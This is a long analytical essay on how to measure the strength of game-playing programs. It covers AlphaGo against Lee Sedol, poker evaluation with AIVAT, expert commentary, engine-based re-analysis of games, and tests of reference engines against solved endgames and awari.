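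DeepMind itself qualified its best-known claim of this kind. At the Wuzhen summit in May 2017, Silver presented the handicaps that the company had measured between programs. The version that beat Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, which had reached a strong amateur level. The version that beat Lee could give three stones to the version that beat Fan, and Master could give three to the version that beat Lee. Andy Okun, who reported from the summit, wrote that Silver cautioned that these stones are not necessarily convertible into handicaps against humans. On the Go forum Life in 19x19, xiayun's *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph* includes notes on the talk by the Reddit user Seigenblues. The warning is stronger in these notes, which say that handicaps between programs don't predict strength against people.

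Professionals told Okun that AlphaGo plays slack moves when it is ahead. A version that receives three stones starts far ahead, so it may give away much of its lead, and the stronger version then catches up more easily than it would against a human who defends every point. If they are right, a three-stone handicap between programs is worth less than one against a professional. KataGo failed to win its 2026 match while giving Shin two stones, which is at least a reason not to take the larger numbers literally.

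Program-against-program results are useful when the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap. Grace notes that three wins over Ke Jie do not by themselves show that AlphaGo was the better player, and adds that Zero beat the May version 89–11. If the May version would beat Ke in more than 11% of games, Zero would beat him in more than half. This inference also assumes transitivity, but it leaves a lot of room for error, since Master's record against professionals suggests a win rate far above 11%.

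### When luck hides skill

In games with dice or cards, unlike Go, even a much longer match can fail to show which player is stronger, because most of the variation in the score comes from luck.

In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Professionals consider that margin huge. Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

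A rough calculation shows why. In simulated games between two programs, Burch and colleagues found that the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If the hands against Claudico varied as much, the standard error over 80,000 hands was

$$\frac{13}{\sqrt{80{,}000}} \approx 0.046$$

big blinds per hand, or 4.6 per 100 hands. The professionals' margin was only about twice that.

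AIVAT is a method that removes much of the luck from the score. It works through the random events of each hand and corrects for them one at a time. An approximate *value function* $u$ estimates how many chips a situation is worth to the program. When a card $o$ comes up, AIVAT adds to the program's result the correction

$$\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)] - u(o),$$

which is the average estimate over all cards that could have come up, minus the estimate for the card that did. Say the next card is equally likely to be good, making the situation worth +10 chips, or bad, making it worth −6. The average is +2. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 8 chips from the program's result, and if the bad card comes, it adds 8.

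Because the probabilities of the cards are known, these corrections average zero even if the value function is inaccurate, so the corrected score is an unbiased estimate of the program's real win rate. A poor value function just removes less of the noise.

Luck also enters through the program's own choices, because good poker players have to vary their actions at random. A program may win a big pot because it happened to bluff at the right time. When the program's exact probabilities for each action are available, AIVAT corrects for these random choices in the same way as for the cards. It also computes how the hand would have ended with each set of private cards the program could have held, and averages the results, weighted by how likely the program was to play that way with those cards. It can do this because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way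 whatever they were.

In the simulated games, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by a little more than 68%. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs only about a tenth as many hands. An earlier method that corrected only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%.

Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each time against five professionals. It finished with fewer chips than it started with, but came out ahead after the AIVAT correction. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) describes the analysis as showing that Pluribus was superhuman. Its corrected win rate was 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. With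 the standard deviation from the two-player simulations as a rough guide, the standard error of the uncorrected result over 10,000 hands would be about 130 thousandths, so chance could easily hide an advantage of 48.

A correction that can turn a loss into a win needs safeguards. Kim and Sandholm, the latter a developer of Pluribus, demonstrated this on the same 10,000 hands by choosing the value function after seeing the results. With one choice, every player at the table appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players consider even a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate, and the players can't all win because one player's gain is another's loss. With other choices, Kim and Sandholm could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had won, or that it had lost. They don't dispute the original result, but they advise fixing the value function before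 looking at the data, because the corrections aren't guaranteed to average out to zero if the function is fitted to the hands being evaluated.

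## Weigh the experts' impression that the game is even

No game in Seoul produced a final score, so the main evidence about margins at the time came from the professionals watching. Several of them thought long stretches of play were even or good for Lee. Their impression is good evidence of near-human strength only if a far stronger program's games would look different to human experts.

### What commentators and DeepMind's team saw

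In game 1, the position seemed to turn in Lee's favour after AlphaGo made what The Korea Times (2016) called "inexplicable mistakes". An Younggil, an 8 dan professional, described AlphaGo's move 80 as "slack", meaning it gave up points for no clear reason. Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether he could trust this commentary. AlphaGo might already have been winning, and move 80 might have removed the last chances for trouble in that part of the board.

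DeepMind's staff could see AlphaGo's win rate, which the commentators could not. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Chouard (2016) described watching the game with Hassabis and Silver. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone to other Google executives, who smiled, and Silver whispered that it was "looking good". Near the end, Redmond still called the game "very close", while Hassabis shook his head. Lee resigned after three and a half hours.

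This account shows that the team knew more than the commentators during the last half hour or so, but not when AlphaGo took the lead or how large it was. Silver also said, judging from the statistics he had seen, that Lee had pushed AlphaGo "to its limits", which suggests that Lee was not hopelessly outmatched.

The disagreement lasted longer in game 2. Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, although the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match* (2016). The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) quotes him more cautiously, saying that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose during the second half, but that the team wasn't very confident towards the end because the commentators kept changing their minds. So even AlphaGo's developers didn't fully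 trust its win rate over the professionals' opinions.

Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead in game 2. Players often praise their opponents after a loss, but Lee wasn't just being polite, since he also said that AlphaGo may have made some questionable moves in game 1 (GeekWire, *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol in Go showdown*).

Professionals disagreed about where Lee had gone wrong. According to a viewer in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, the 9 dan commentator Myungwan Kim had seen no mistakes by Lee around move 150 of 211, except perhaps not starting a fight at the top. Yoo Changhyuk, another 9 dan, blamed mistakes that Lee made in overtime. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. If AlphaGo's estimated win rate was right, Lee was already losing before his overtime mistakes, because of moves that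 Kim hadn't criticised.

The best record of AlphaGo's win rate during a game comes from game 5. DeepMind published commentaries on the match in September 2016 that included the program's assessments during play, as Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, reported. The commentary on game 5, by Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), in *Challenge Match*, gives these figures:

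| After move | AlphaGo's win rate | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | The opening is nearly even |
| 68 | Above 70% | AlphaGo has lost a group on the left but gained at the bottom |
| 80 | 76% | Lee has just chosen safety over a fight in the centre |
| 90 | 84% | Lee has failed to reduce AlphaGo's centre |
| 106 | 86% | AlphaGo has protected a corner |
| 144 | 92% | The endgame is about to begin |

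Commentators went back and forth until the end about who was ahead in this game. Their impression that it was close and AlphaGo's 92% win rate can both be correct, because a commentator who calls a game close is usually talking about the margin in points, while AlphaGo's win rate was an estimate of how likely that margin was to hold. Fan and colleagues write that the gap in the sequence AlphaGo had planned around move 144 was small, but that its endgame analysis was trustworthy. A two-point lead with 140 moves left is small, but it may be nearly decisive for a player who rarely loses points in the endgame.

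### How maximising the chance of winning hides a lead

Suppose AlphaGo, which gave no weight to the margin, is ahead and has two options:

| Move | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.5 points |
| B | 85% | 8 points |

AlphaGo plays A. A human who counts territory sees that B would have gained 6.5 more points on average and calls A slack.

If we assume that the final margin follows a normal distribution, we can work out what AlphaGo gets in return for those points. The chance of winning is then

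$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average margin, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For move A, a 90% chance with an average of 1.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. For move B, it is about 7.7 points. Move A might settle a border, for example, while move B starts a fight that usually goes well but occasionally costs AlphaGo a group.

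These choices also make the game harder for humans to judge. Suppose a commentator's estimate of the margin is typically off by 5 points in either direction. The commentator will name the wrong leader about 5% of the time when the true lead is 8 points, and about 38% of the time when it is 1.5 points. So if a program has converted a large, risky lead into a small, safe one, we would expect commentators to keep changing their minds about who is ahead.

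Players had seen this in earlier programs. A participant in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs Alpha go* wrote that programs tend to start losing points once they are ahead, until they win by only half a point. The participant also criticised the Korean commentators for treating such losses as mistakes.

This explanation applies only when the program is ahead. A program in an even position has no lead to trade, so the explanation can't account for points it loses there. A program that is behind has to take risks to catch up.

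KataGo chooses its moves differently because it also estimates the *score lead*, which is the number of points by which a side will win, and gives it some weight. In a simplified version, the program adds a small bonus for each expected point to its win rate. Move A is ahead by 5 percentage points of win rate, and move B by 6.5 points of margin. The program therefore switches to B if the bonus is more than

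$$\frac{5}{6.5} \approx 0.77$$

percentage points of win rate for each point of margin. With a smaller bonus, it still plays A, but it will choose the larger margin when two moves are almost equally safe.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in 2026 that KataGo is "no longer slack" for this reason. A narrow result against KataGo is more informative than one against AlphaGo because KataGo is less likely to let its lead shrink.

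### Why humans can misjudge who is ahead

The margin may also be larger than it looks. Strong players can count settled territory almost exactly, but they have to estimate *influence*, which is the help stones give their owner in later fights or in building territory nearby. Its value depends on the rest of the board. Fan and colleagues report that professionals generally agree judgment is the hardest part of Go.

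Later versions of AlphaGo played moves that contradicted established human opinions about influence. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which the program, playing Black, placed six stones along the second line from the edge and got only 4 points of territory. Go players consider such moves terrible because they give the opponent strength facing the centre. AlphaGo used the stones to keep White's groups apart, then gradually reduced White's influence from both sides and reached a winning position. A human who counted the territory after the sixth stone would have concluded that White had done well.

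Another example was an early corner invasion that textbooks rejected because it gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo gave away less by leaving out some of the usual follow-up moves, and at least one professional soon tried this version in an official game. Baker and Fan were describing their own company's program, but professionals copied its moves, which suggests that they found the new valuation convincing.

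A human can also lose without making any mistake large enough to notice. Morse told Lantz that strong humans usually lose to AI through a "slow grind". The human sometimes makes an error of perhaps 3 points, but most of the loss comes from moves that are 0.1 or 0.2 points worse than the best. Five errors of 0.2 points lose as much as a single one-point mistake, but nobody would point to any of them as the reason for the loss.

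Lee played 105 moves in game 2. If he had lost an average of 0.1 points per move compared with AlphaGo, the total would have been 10.5 points. Each loss would have been too small for a commentator to notice, which fits Kim's impression that Lee had made almost no mistakes.

Morse was speaking about humans and modern engines in general, though, and he started playing Go only after the Seoul match. He described one way Lee could have lost, but that isn't evidence that Lee lost that way. A human who is only slightly stronger than an opponent can also win through small gains. We would learn more about AlphaGo's strength from the number of points lost this way than from the absence of visible mistakes.

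### The rival explanation: a habit of Monte Carlo search

After game 4, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that the even-looking games came from a habit of Monte Carlo search and not from hidden strength.

Such a habit could arise because AlphaGo's search records only wins and losses. When the program is far ahead, twenty moves may all have win rates between 98% and 99%. Small errors in the estimates then decide which move it plays, even if some of those moves lose 5 points. The program gives up these points because its objective barely distinguishes between the moves, not because doing so makes the win safer.

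Programs much weaker than AlphaGo also gave points away once they were ahead, so a narrow win doesn't indicate great strength. This behavior makes the margin less informative, because a program slightly better than Lee and one far better than Lee could both win by a little.

A third possibility is that the games were close because the players were about equally strong. The three explanations make different predictions:

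| Evidence | Giving up points for safety | Indifference between winning moves | Players of about equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the program loses points | When it is ahead | When it is far ahead | At any stage, including in even positions |
| Effect of those moves on the chance of winning, according to a reference engine | Usually a small rise | Almost none | Often a clear drop |
| Margins against much weaker opponents | Often narrow | Often narrow | Usually wide |

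The most direct test is to remove the program's lead by changing komi so that the position is exactly even and every point can decide the game. A program that had only been careless with a lead should then stop losing points, while one that plays inaccurately will continue to lose them. KataGo's developers used a similar method for training. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, they set komi in the starting positions for one difficult problem to the value that KataGo estimated to be fair, so the program had to play precisely for points to win.

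This test can't be run on the AlphaGo of 2016, because DeepMind never released the program, but it can be approximated from the game records. If AlphaGo lost few points while its win rate was near 50% and many more once it was above 90%, that would support one of the first two explanations. If it lost points at the same rate throughout, the games were probably as close as they looked.

### Deep Blue in 1997: experts who saw too much

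In Seoul, some professionals thought AlphaGo was doing worse than it was. Experts can also make the opposite mistake and credit a program with abilities it doesn't have. The best-known examples come from Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue.

Deep Blue was losing game 1 when it made an odd rook move on turn 44, and it resigned one move later. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) describes how Kasparov and his assistant Frederic Friedel tried to make sense of the move that night. They found that the more natural alternative also lost, but only after about twenty more moves. This suggested that Deep Blue had looked that far ahead and rejected the alternative.

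Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, gave Nate Silver a simpler explanation for the move. A bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it picked one at random. Campbell is a first-hand source for what caused the move, but he couldn't observe how much it affected Kasparov, who won that game. The popular claim that the bug made Kasparov lose the match is therefore much less certain than the bug itself.

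Kasparov resigned game 2 after Deep Blue's 45th move. His team told him the next day that he could have looked for a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent can't escape. In the documentary *Game Over: Kasparov and the Machine* (2003), the chess journalist Mig Greengard said the final position was a draw and one of Deep Blue's last moves was a terrible error.

Kasparov may have missed the draw because he believed that Deep Blue understood the position deeply, which gave him less reason to suspect that it had just allowed one. In a May 1997 essay for Time, he wrote that the program had shown "a very human sense of danger" in this game by declining a short-term advantage.

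Deep Blue played some excellent moves in game 2, and Kasparov was right to notice them. But if he inferred from those moves that its last ones must be sound too, he was mistaken. Spectators risk making the same mistake when they see AlphaGo win with a strange move and then look for a deep purpose behind all its other strange moves.

### When to defer to the engine

Yudkowsky supported his rule of siding with AlphaGo against human critics by comparing Go to the stock market. Prices sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, but an ordinary observer can't tell in advance whether they are too high or too low. Similarly, AlphaGo doesn't play perfectly, but the rule assumes that humans can't identify its mistakes.

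Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the engine errs in the type of position at hand. Let $e$ be the share of its moves in such positions that are mistakes, $d$ the chance that an expert objects to a real mistake, and $a$ the chance that the expert objects to a good move. When the expert objects, the chance that the engine really made a mistake is

$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)\,a}.$$

Suppose the expert objects to half of all serious mistakes and to 5% of good moves. If the engine makes a serious mistake in one move out of 200, only about 5% of the expert's objections are right, so deferring to the engine is sensible. But in a type of position where the engine makes a serious mistake 30% of the time, about 81% of the objections are right, even though the expert is no better than before. The engine may still be superhuman on average.

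Game 4 appears to have reached a position of the second type. Anyone who followed Yudkowsky's rule at move 79 would have sided with AlphaGo against the humans who correctly thought the move was a mistake.

A stable win rate doesn't settle such a disagreement. In game 5, AlphaGo played move 58 and promptly lost a group. Fan and colleagues call the move foolish from a human perspective, but they found that the win rate had barely changed and concluded that AlphaGo wasn't confused as it had been in game 4. However, the win rate hadn't dropped immediately after the mistake in game 4 either, so a stable win rate may mean that the engine has correctly accounted for a loss or that it has overlooked one.

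Later moves were better evidence in game 5. AlphaGo got some use out of the dead stones, its win rate climbed above 70% by move 68, and it won the game. But Fan and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game earlier. Move 58 could have been a real mistake even though AlphaGo kept its lead.

Morse described studying a game that KataGo played against itself and thinking it had missed a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead. The search data showed that KataGo's search had found the move, and that KataGo had allowed it because that line was the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point. Without the data, he would have taken the game as evidence of a fault.

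But people still find errors in current engines. In his commentaries, Shin Jin-seo has sometimes rejected a move KataGo recommended and named one he considers correct, according to Morse. KataGo's developers welcome positions where it misreads whether a group will live, and train it on them. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* mentions circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

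Chess endgames with few pieces allow a stricter check because computers have solved them. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes research in which even the strongest available neural network, combined with deep search, couldn't correctly play some difficult five-piece endgames. In some cases, the network alone picked the correct move, but adding a small search changed it to a wrong one.

The type of objection matters too. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences in their 2026 match, while KataGo was much better at judging the resulting positions. This is one teacher's opinion, but it suggests a more useful rule than always deferring. If a professional says a move is slack, too early or on the wrong side of the board, the engine is probably right. If the professional shows a specific sequence that captures a group, the judge should play it out.

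### What commentary can still be used for

Commentary is most useful as a list of moves to examine. During a match, a judge could ask each professional to write down every suspected mistake, the move they would have preferred and the sequence they expect to follow. A stronger engine can check these claims later. Move 79 of game 4 would be on such a list, but so would many good moves that looked strange. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, noted that AlphaGo's move 15 in game 2 broke with professional practice but later worked well with moves 29 and 37. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), Redmond first took move 37 for a transmission error, but KataGo's later analysis also chose that move after one extra exchange.

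To test the impression that a game is even, the judge could also ask the commentators for numbers. At moves 50, 100 and 150, each would privately estimate the margin in points and each side's chance of winning. The estimates have to be separate because commentators who share a broadcast influence one another. Asking for both numbers would distinguish a small margin from an uncertain result, since "close" can mean either.

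The same professionals should do this for games between top humans, without knowing which games involve a program. If they identify the leader in human games but often fail when a program is winning, then the program's games do mislead them. If they are wrong equally often in both, the confusion in Seoul reflects the difficulty of judging Go positions, not anything special about AlphaGo.

Commentary can also help explain the human's decisions. Fan and colleagues think Lee's apparent success on the left side in game 5 made him too comfortable, leading him to play safe at move 79 when he would normally have fought. If so, AlphaGo gained from Lee's misjudgement, which its own odd play had encouraged. An engine would show how many points move 79 lost but not why Lee chose it.

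## Re-analyse the games with a stronger engine

With an engine stronger than both players, an analyst can estimate how much each of the 1,033 moves in the five Seoul games worsened the player's position. This gives a much larger sample than the five results, and it shows whether a program lost points through many small errors or a few very large ones.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, rates chess players by the quality of their moves because moves provide more data than results. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) notes that a professional may consider 50 games in a year a lot. At 40 moves a game, those games contain 2,000 decisions. Decisions within one game are related, so they carry less information than 2,000 separate games would, but far more than 50 results.

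### The procedure

1. Choose a reference engine that is stronger than both players, and state the evidence for this. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, ideally want a judge so far ahead of the best humans that it can serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide.
2. Enter the rules and komi that the players used. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a position on a 7-by-7 board where one of Black's moves appears to be optimal under Japanese rules but costs two points under Chinese rules. With the wrong setting, an analyst would record a mistake that the player never made.
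3. Fix the engine's version and its number of visits, and use the same number for every position.
4. Search the position before the move to find the engine's best move. Then search the position after that best move and the position after the move from the game. The engine gives few visits to moves it considers bad, so its estimate for the actual move in the first search may be poor.
5. Record the point loss and the change in win rate.
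6. Repeat the analysis with perhaps ten times as many visits, and then with a second engine.
7. Run the same analysis on games between top humans, to have a baseline.

If $S$ is the expected final score for the player who moved, then

$$\text{point loss} = S(\text{after the best move}) - S(\text{after the move played}).$$

Some of these values will be negative, because the move from the game sometimes scores better than the engine's choice once the engine examines both. The analyst should keep the negative values. Suppose a player always chooses a different move from the engine's that is exactly as good, and the estimated difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the analyst changes every negative value to zero, this player will appear to lose an average of $0.5/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.2$ points per move, or about 20 points over 100 moves, despite having lost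 none.

The baseline is necessary because top humans also make very large errors. In the forum thread *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, a user went through a game between Lee and Lee Changho, another leading Korean professional. KataGo found almost no errors in the opening, but nearly every move from 150 to 181 lost a lot of points. Lee Changho won despite a mistake at move 181 that lost 12.1 points. The user didn't give the number of visits, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, someone who had never looked at human games this way might take a 12-point error in a program's game for a bug.

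A large analysis of professional Go, which Keren (2026) cites in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, found that human decisions improved after superhuman engines appeared, so the baseline games for a program from 2016 should date from 2016 or earlier.

### A fragment with numbers

Here is an invented fragment from the middle of a game. Scores are from Black's side, so +2.0 means the reference engine predicts that Black will win by two points.

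| Move | Player | Score after the best move | Score after the move played | Point loss | Black's win rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Black | +2.0 | +1.7 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 62 | White | +1.7 | +1.7 | 0 | 58% |
| 63 | Black | +1.7 | +1.4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 64 | White | +1.4 | +1.8 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 65 | Black | +1.8 | −4.2 | 6.0 | 30% |
| 66 | White | −4.2 | −4.0 | 0.2 | 31% |

Black lost 6.6 points over three moves and White lost 0.6. The difference is 6 points, which matches the change in score from +2.0 to −4.0. In a real analysis the sums rarely match exactly, because the engine's estimate for a position changes as the game goes on. A large mismatch means at least one of its estimates was wrong.

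Black lost an average of 2.2 points per move, but no single move lost about that much. Two were slightly inaccurate and one was a serious mistake.

The same problem arises over longer stretches. Imagine two programs that each play 20 moves:

| | Program D | Program E |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.3 points on every move | 6 points on one move, none on the other 19 |
| Total loss | 6 points | 6 points |
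| Average loss | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median loss | 0.3 | 0 |
| Largest loss | 0.3 | 6 |

Program D loses about 0.3 points on every move. If top humans do too, it plays at about their level, and fixing any single move would save it only 0.3 points. Program E plays perfectly except in one position, where it loses 6 points. This suggests that it is superhuman but has a bug. If its developers fix the bug, it will stop losing points altogether, but if an opponent learns to recreate the position, it will lose 6 points every time.

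Program E's record is also easier to check than Program D's. If the reference engine's estimates are typically off by 0.5 points, none of Program D's individual losses can be distinguished from zero. Only their total is informative, and if the errors are independent, it is uncertain by about $0.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.2$ points. If the engine is also biased against Program D's style by 0.1 points per move, that bias accounts for a third of the total. Program E's loss is twelve times the typical error, and the analyst can search that one position with a million visits.

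A few moves can decide a game while hardly changing a player's average move quality. Keren ran chess games between two copies of the engine Stockfish, both weakened to 1,500 Elo, while a full-strength copy supplied a few of White's moves. White scored about 51% without help. Five strong moves at random moments raised this to 58.5%, and a single strong move at a well-chosen moment raised it to 70.5%, a gain of about 140 Elo points over playing without help.

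### Where the numbers mislead

Win rates stop responding to mistakes when a game is nearly decided. Suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution around the expected score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The same 6-point mistake then has very different effects:

| Expected score before | Expected score after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +14 | Above 99.9% | 99.7% |
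| +3 | −3 | 73% | 27% |
| −14 | −20 | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |

An analyst who looks only at win rates will miss the first and last of these mistakes. Point loss records all three equally, but it counts a one-point mistake near the end of a game as only one point, even if that mistake turns a certain win into a certain loss.

Point loss also penalises a program that gives up points to make its win safer, as AlphaGo may have done. The analyst should therefore report losses separately for positions where the program's win rate was, say, between 10% and 90%, and for positions outside that range.

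The engine's win rates also apply to play at its own level, so they need adjusting for weaker players. Keren fitted a separate correction for each move number, based on how games between the weakened engines ended, and got substantially better results from the corrected estimates.

Another common measure, move-matching, is the share of a player's moves that match the judge's first choice. It favours players who resemble the judge. Suppose three moves are equally good, and a program trained like the judge picks the judge's choice 80% of the time, while an unrelated program picks it a third of the time. The first program looks much stronger, even though its moves are no better. Point loss largely avoids this problem, but a judge may still overrate the kinds of moves it tends to choose. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that an engine trained on certain players' games may favour their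 style.

Related engines can also share blind spots, which weakens the check with a second engine. Suppose two engines each misjudge 2% of positions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of positions. If half of each engine's errors are in the same positions, both are wrong in at least 1%, or 25 times as often. Agreement between two versions of KataGo is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. One known shared blind spot is the ring-shaped groups that the cyclic attack exploits.

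Finally, easy positions lower any player's average error. In Go, once a large group has died, both players may make 80 obvious moves without losing a point, and their averages improve. Weak opponents have a similar effect. Strong chess players often make very small errors against them, and much larger ones against opponents who set difficult problems. A program that won most of its games comfortably will therefore look more accurate than one that had harder games.

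Players who prefer simple positions tend to make fewer errors, so ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates* reported an estimate of how complex each player's positions were alongside the error scores. A Go analyst could estimate complexity by counting how often the engine's preferred move changes as it searches longer. Comparing programs and humans only in positions of similar complexity removes some of the distortion.

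### Testing the judge against perfect play

A reference engine only estimates how good a move is. The best way to measure its accuracy would be to compare it with a player that never errs. No such player exists for full games of Go, but one does for some endgames, very small boards and a few simpler games.

Asmaul Husna and Martin Müller of the University of Alberta tested KataGo on Go endgames that a program can solve exactly. In these endgames, most of the board is settled and several small, independent fights remain. The program splits the board into these fights, computes the value of each, and uses the values to find a move that guarantees the best possible result. If several fights are still candidates, it searches through them.

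*Analysing KataGo* started with 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake loses the game. Husna and Müller also used versions of these problems in which the fights are more clearly separated, and generated more positions by letting the solver play perfectly from some of them. They then counted how often KataGo chose an optimal move. The figures below are averages over five runs.

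| Test set | Positions | Strong network without search | Strong network with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Problems with the fights separated | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94% | 98% |
| Simplified variants of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are much easier, partly because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves. But even an engine with a high success rate per position can make a mistake over a whole game. When KataGo played White against the solver from the positions in the third row, using 500 visits a move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games. An engine that is right 98.3% of the time would keep the win through six such decisions in about 90% of games.

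More search didn't reliably help. When Husna and Müller doubled the visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one of the original problems, White has a single winning move, yet KataGo's win rate stayed below 40% for every move. After 25,600 visits, nearly all of its search went to a losing move. In another position, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later replaced it with a losing one. Its win rates there had been high for winning and losing moves alike.

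An analyst who repeats an analysis with more visits can't assume the second answer is correct. If the two answers differ, the position is uncertain, and the answer from the larger search may be the wrong one.

These problems are unusually difficult, though, and the best move is worth only slightly more than the alternatives. According to Husna and Müller, KataGo often takes a simple capture that is worth slightly less than the best move. If KataGo rates a professional's endgame move as a half-point mistake, KataGo may well be wrong. The results give no reason to doubt KataGo when it finds a 10-point mistake in the same kind of position. But they don't cover large middle-game fights, where misjudging a group can make the engine's evaluation wrong by dozens of points.

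On a 7-by-7 Go board, analysts can examine whole games. For many years, most of them believed that Black wins by 9 points with perfect play under Japanese rules. In 2020, analysts using KataGo found a strong reply for White that most earlier analyses had missed, which makes the likely result a Black win by 8 points. A program by Chou and colleagues had found the key moves in 2011, but it didn't play perfectly afterwards, so nobody drew the right conclusion.

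KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* is based on an opening book, which is a large tree of positions. A special algorithm kept expanding the tree, and KataGo evaluated the positions. This larger analysis corrected several errors in KataGo's live judgment, even though the board has only 49 points. KataGo's developers don't claim to have proved the 8-point result, and they acknowledge that the engine may still be missing something.

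The clearest reason to be wary of judges that seem nearly perfect comes from a simpler game, awari. In this African board game, two players move 48 stones around twelve pits, and each tries to capture more than half the stones. In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the exact result of all 889 billion positions that can arise and found that the game is a draw with perfect play.

They then used this database to check the eight games between the top programs, Marvin and Softwari, at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Both programs already had complete tables for positions with 34 or fewer stones, and people expected them to play almost perfectly.

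| | Marvin | Softwari |
|---|---|---|
| Match score | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct moves | 82% | 87% |
| Average loss per move | 0.27 stones | 0.25 stones |
| Average loss per wrong move | 1.5 stones | 1.9 stones |

The last row follows from the two above it. Softwari made fewer mistakes than Marvin, but they were larger on average. It played slightly better overall and still lost the match. Marvin won the decisive final game despite 13 wrong moves. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21.

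The original commentary on these games contained mistakes, too. It described Softwari as staying at least two stones behind after an early error in the final game, but Softwari drew level three times. The commentary also recommended a move that loses a stone.

Either program would still have been useful for finding large errors. An engine that typically loses a quarter of a stone per move can reliably detect an error that loses six stones, but it can't show whether a player who loses 0.25 per move is better than one who loses 0.27. In Go too, the reference engine can be imperfect as long as its errors are much smaller than the differences it has to measure.

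### What the method has found in chess

In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko of the University of Ljubljana tried to compare world champions who never played each other. They analysed the champions' games from World Championship matches with the chess program Crafty and measured how much worse each player's moves were, on average, than the moves Crafty rated best. They also estimated how difficult the positions were, so that calm players would not look better just because they avoided complications. Guid and Bratko's *Computers choose* presented the study to chess players as an answer to who was the strongest of all time.

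The obvious objection was that Crafty was weaker than the players it was used to judge. In the review *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis doubted that comparing players' moves with Crafty's evaluations could determine their strength. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that Crafty, at the search depth used in the study, was clearly inferior to other engines and to the champions, and that the ranking of the champions changed with Crafty's search depth. Guid, Perez and Bratko later examined how far Crafty's analysis could be trusted, given that it was rated below many of the players.

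A weak engine can still rank players correctly if its errors affect everyone equally. Suppose one champion really loses 0.10 pawns per move and another loses 0.14. If Crafty's errors add 0.08 to both, the champions appear to lose 0.18 and 0.22, which keeps them in the right order. ChessBase reports that several studies found such scores likely to produce sensible rankings, even though the scores depend on the engine.

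But the order can reverse if the better player often chooses positions that the judge evaluates badly. If Crafty's misjudgements add 0.14 to that player's losses, that player appears to lose 0.24 and the other 0.22. This is a serious risk when the player is a program that may be superhuman, because a weak judge will count some of its best moves as errors. This happens more often as the program gets stronger, so a weak judge could make a far superior program look only slightly better than humans.

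Regan and Haworth used deeper analysis and a different method. They didn't just average the errors, but modelled how likely a player is to choose each available move. Their formulas have two parameters. The *sensitivity* $s$ is lower for players who notice small differences between moves, and the *consistency* $c$ is higher for players who rarely make large mistakes. In a simple formula of this type, a move that is $\delta$ pawns worse than the best one gets the weight

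$$e^{-(\delta/s)^c},$$

and dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives the probabilities.

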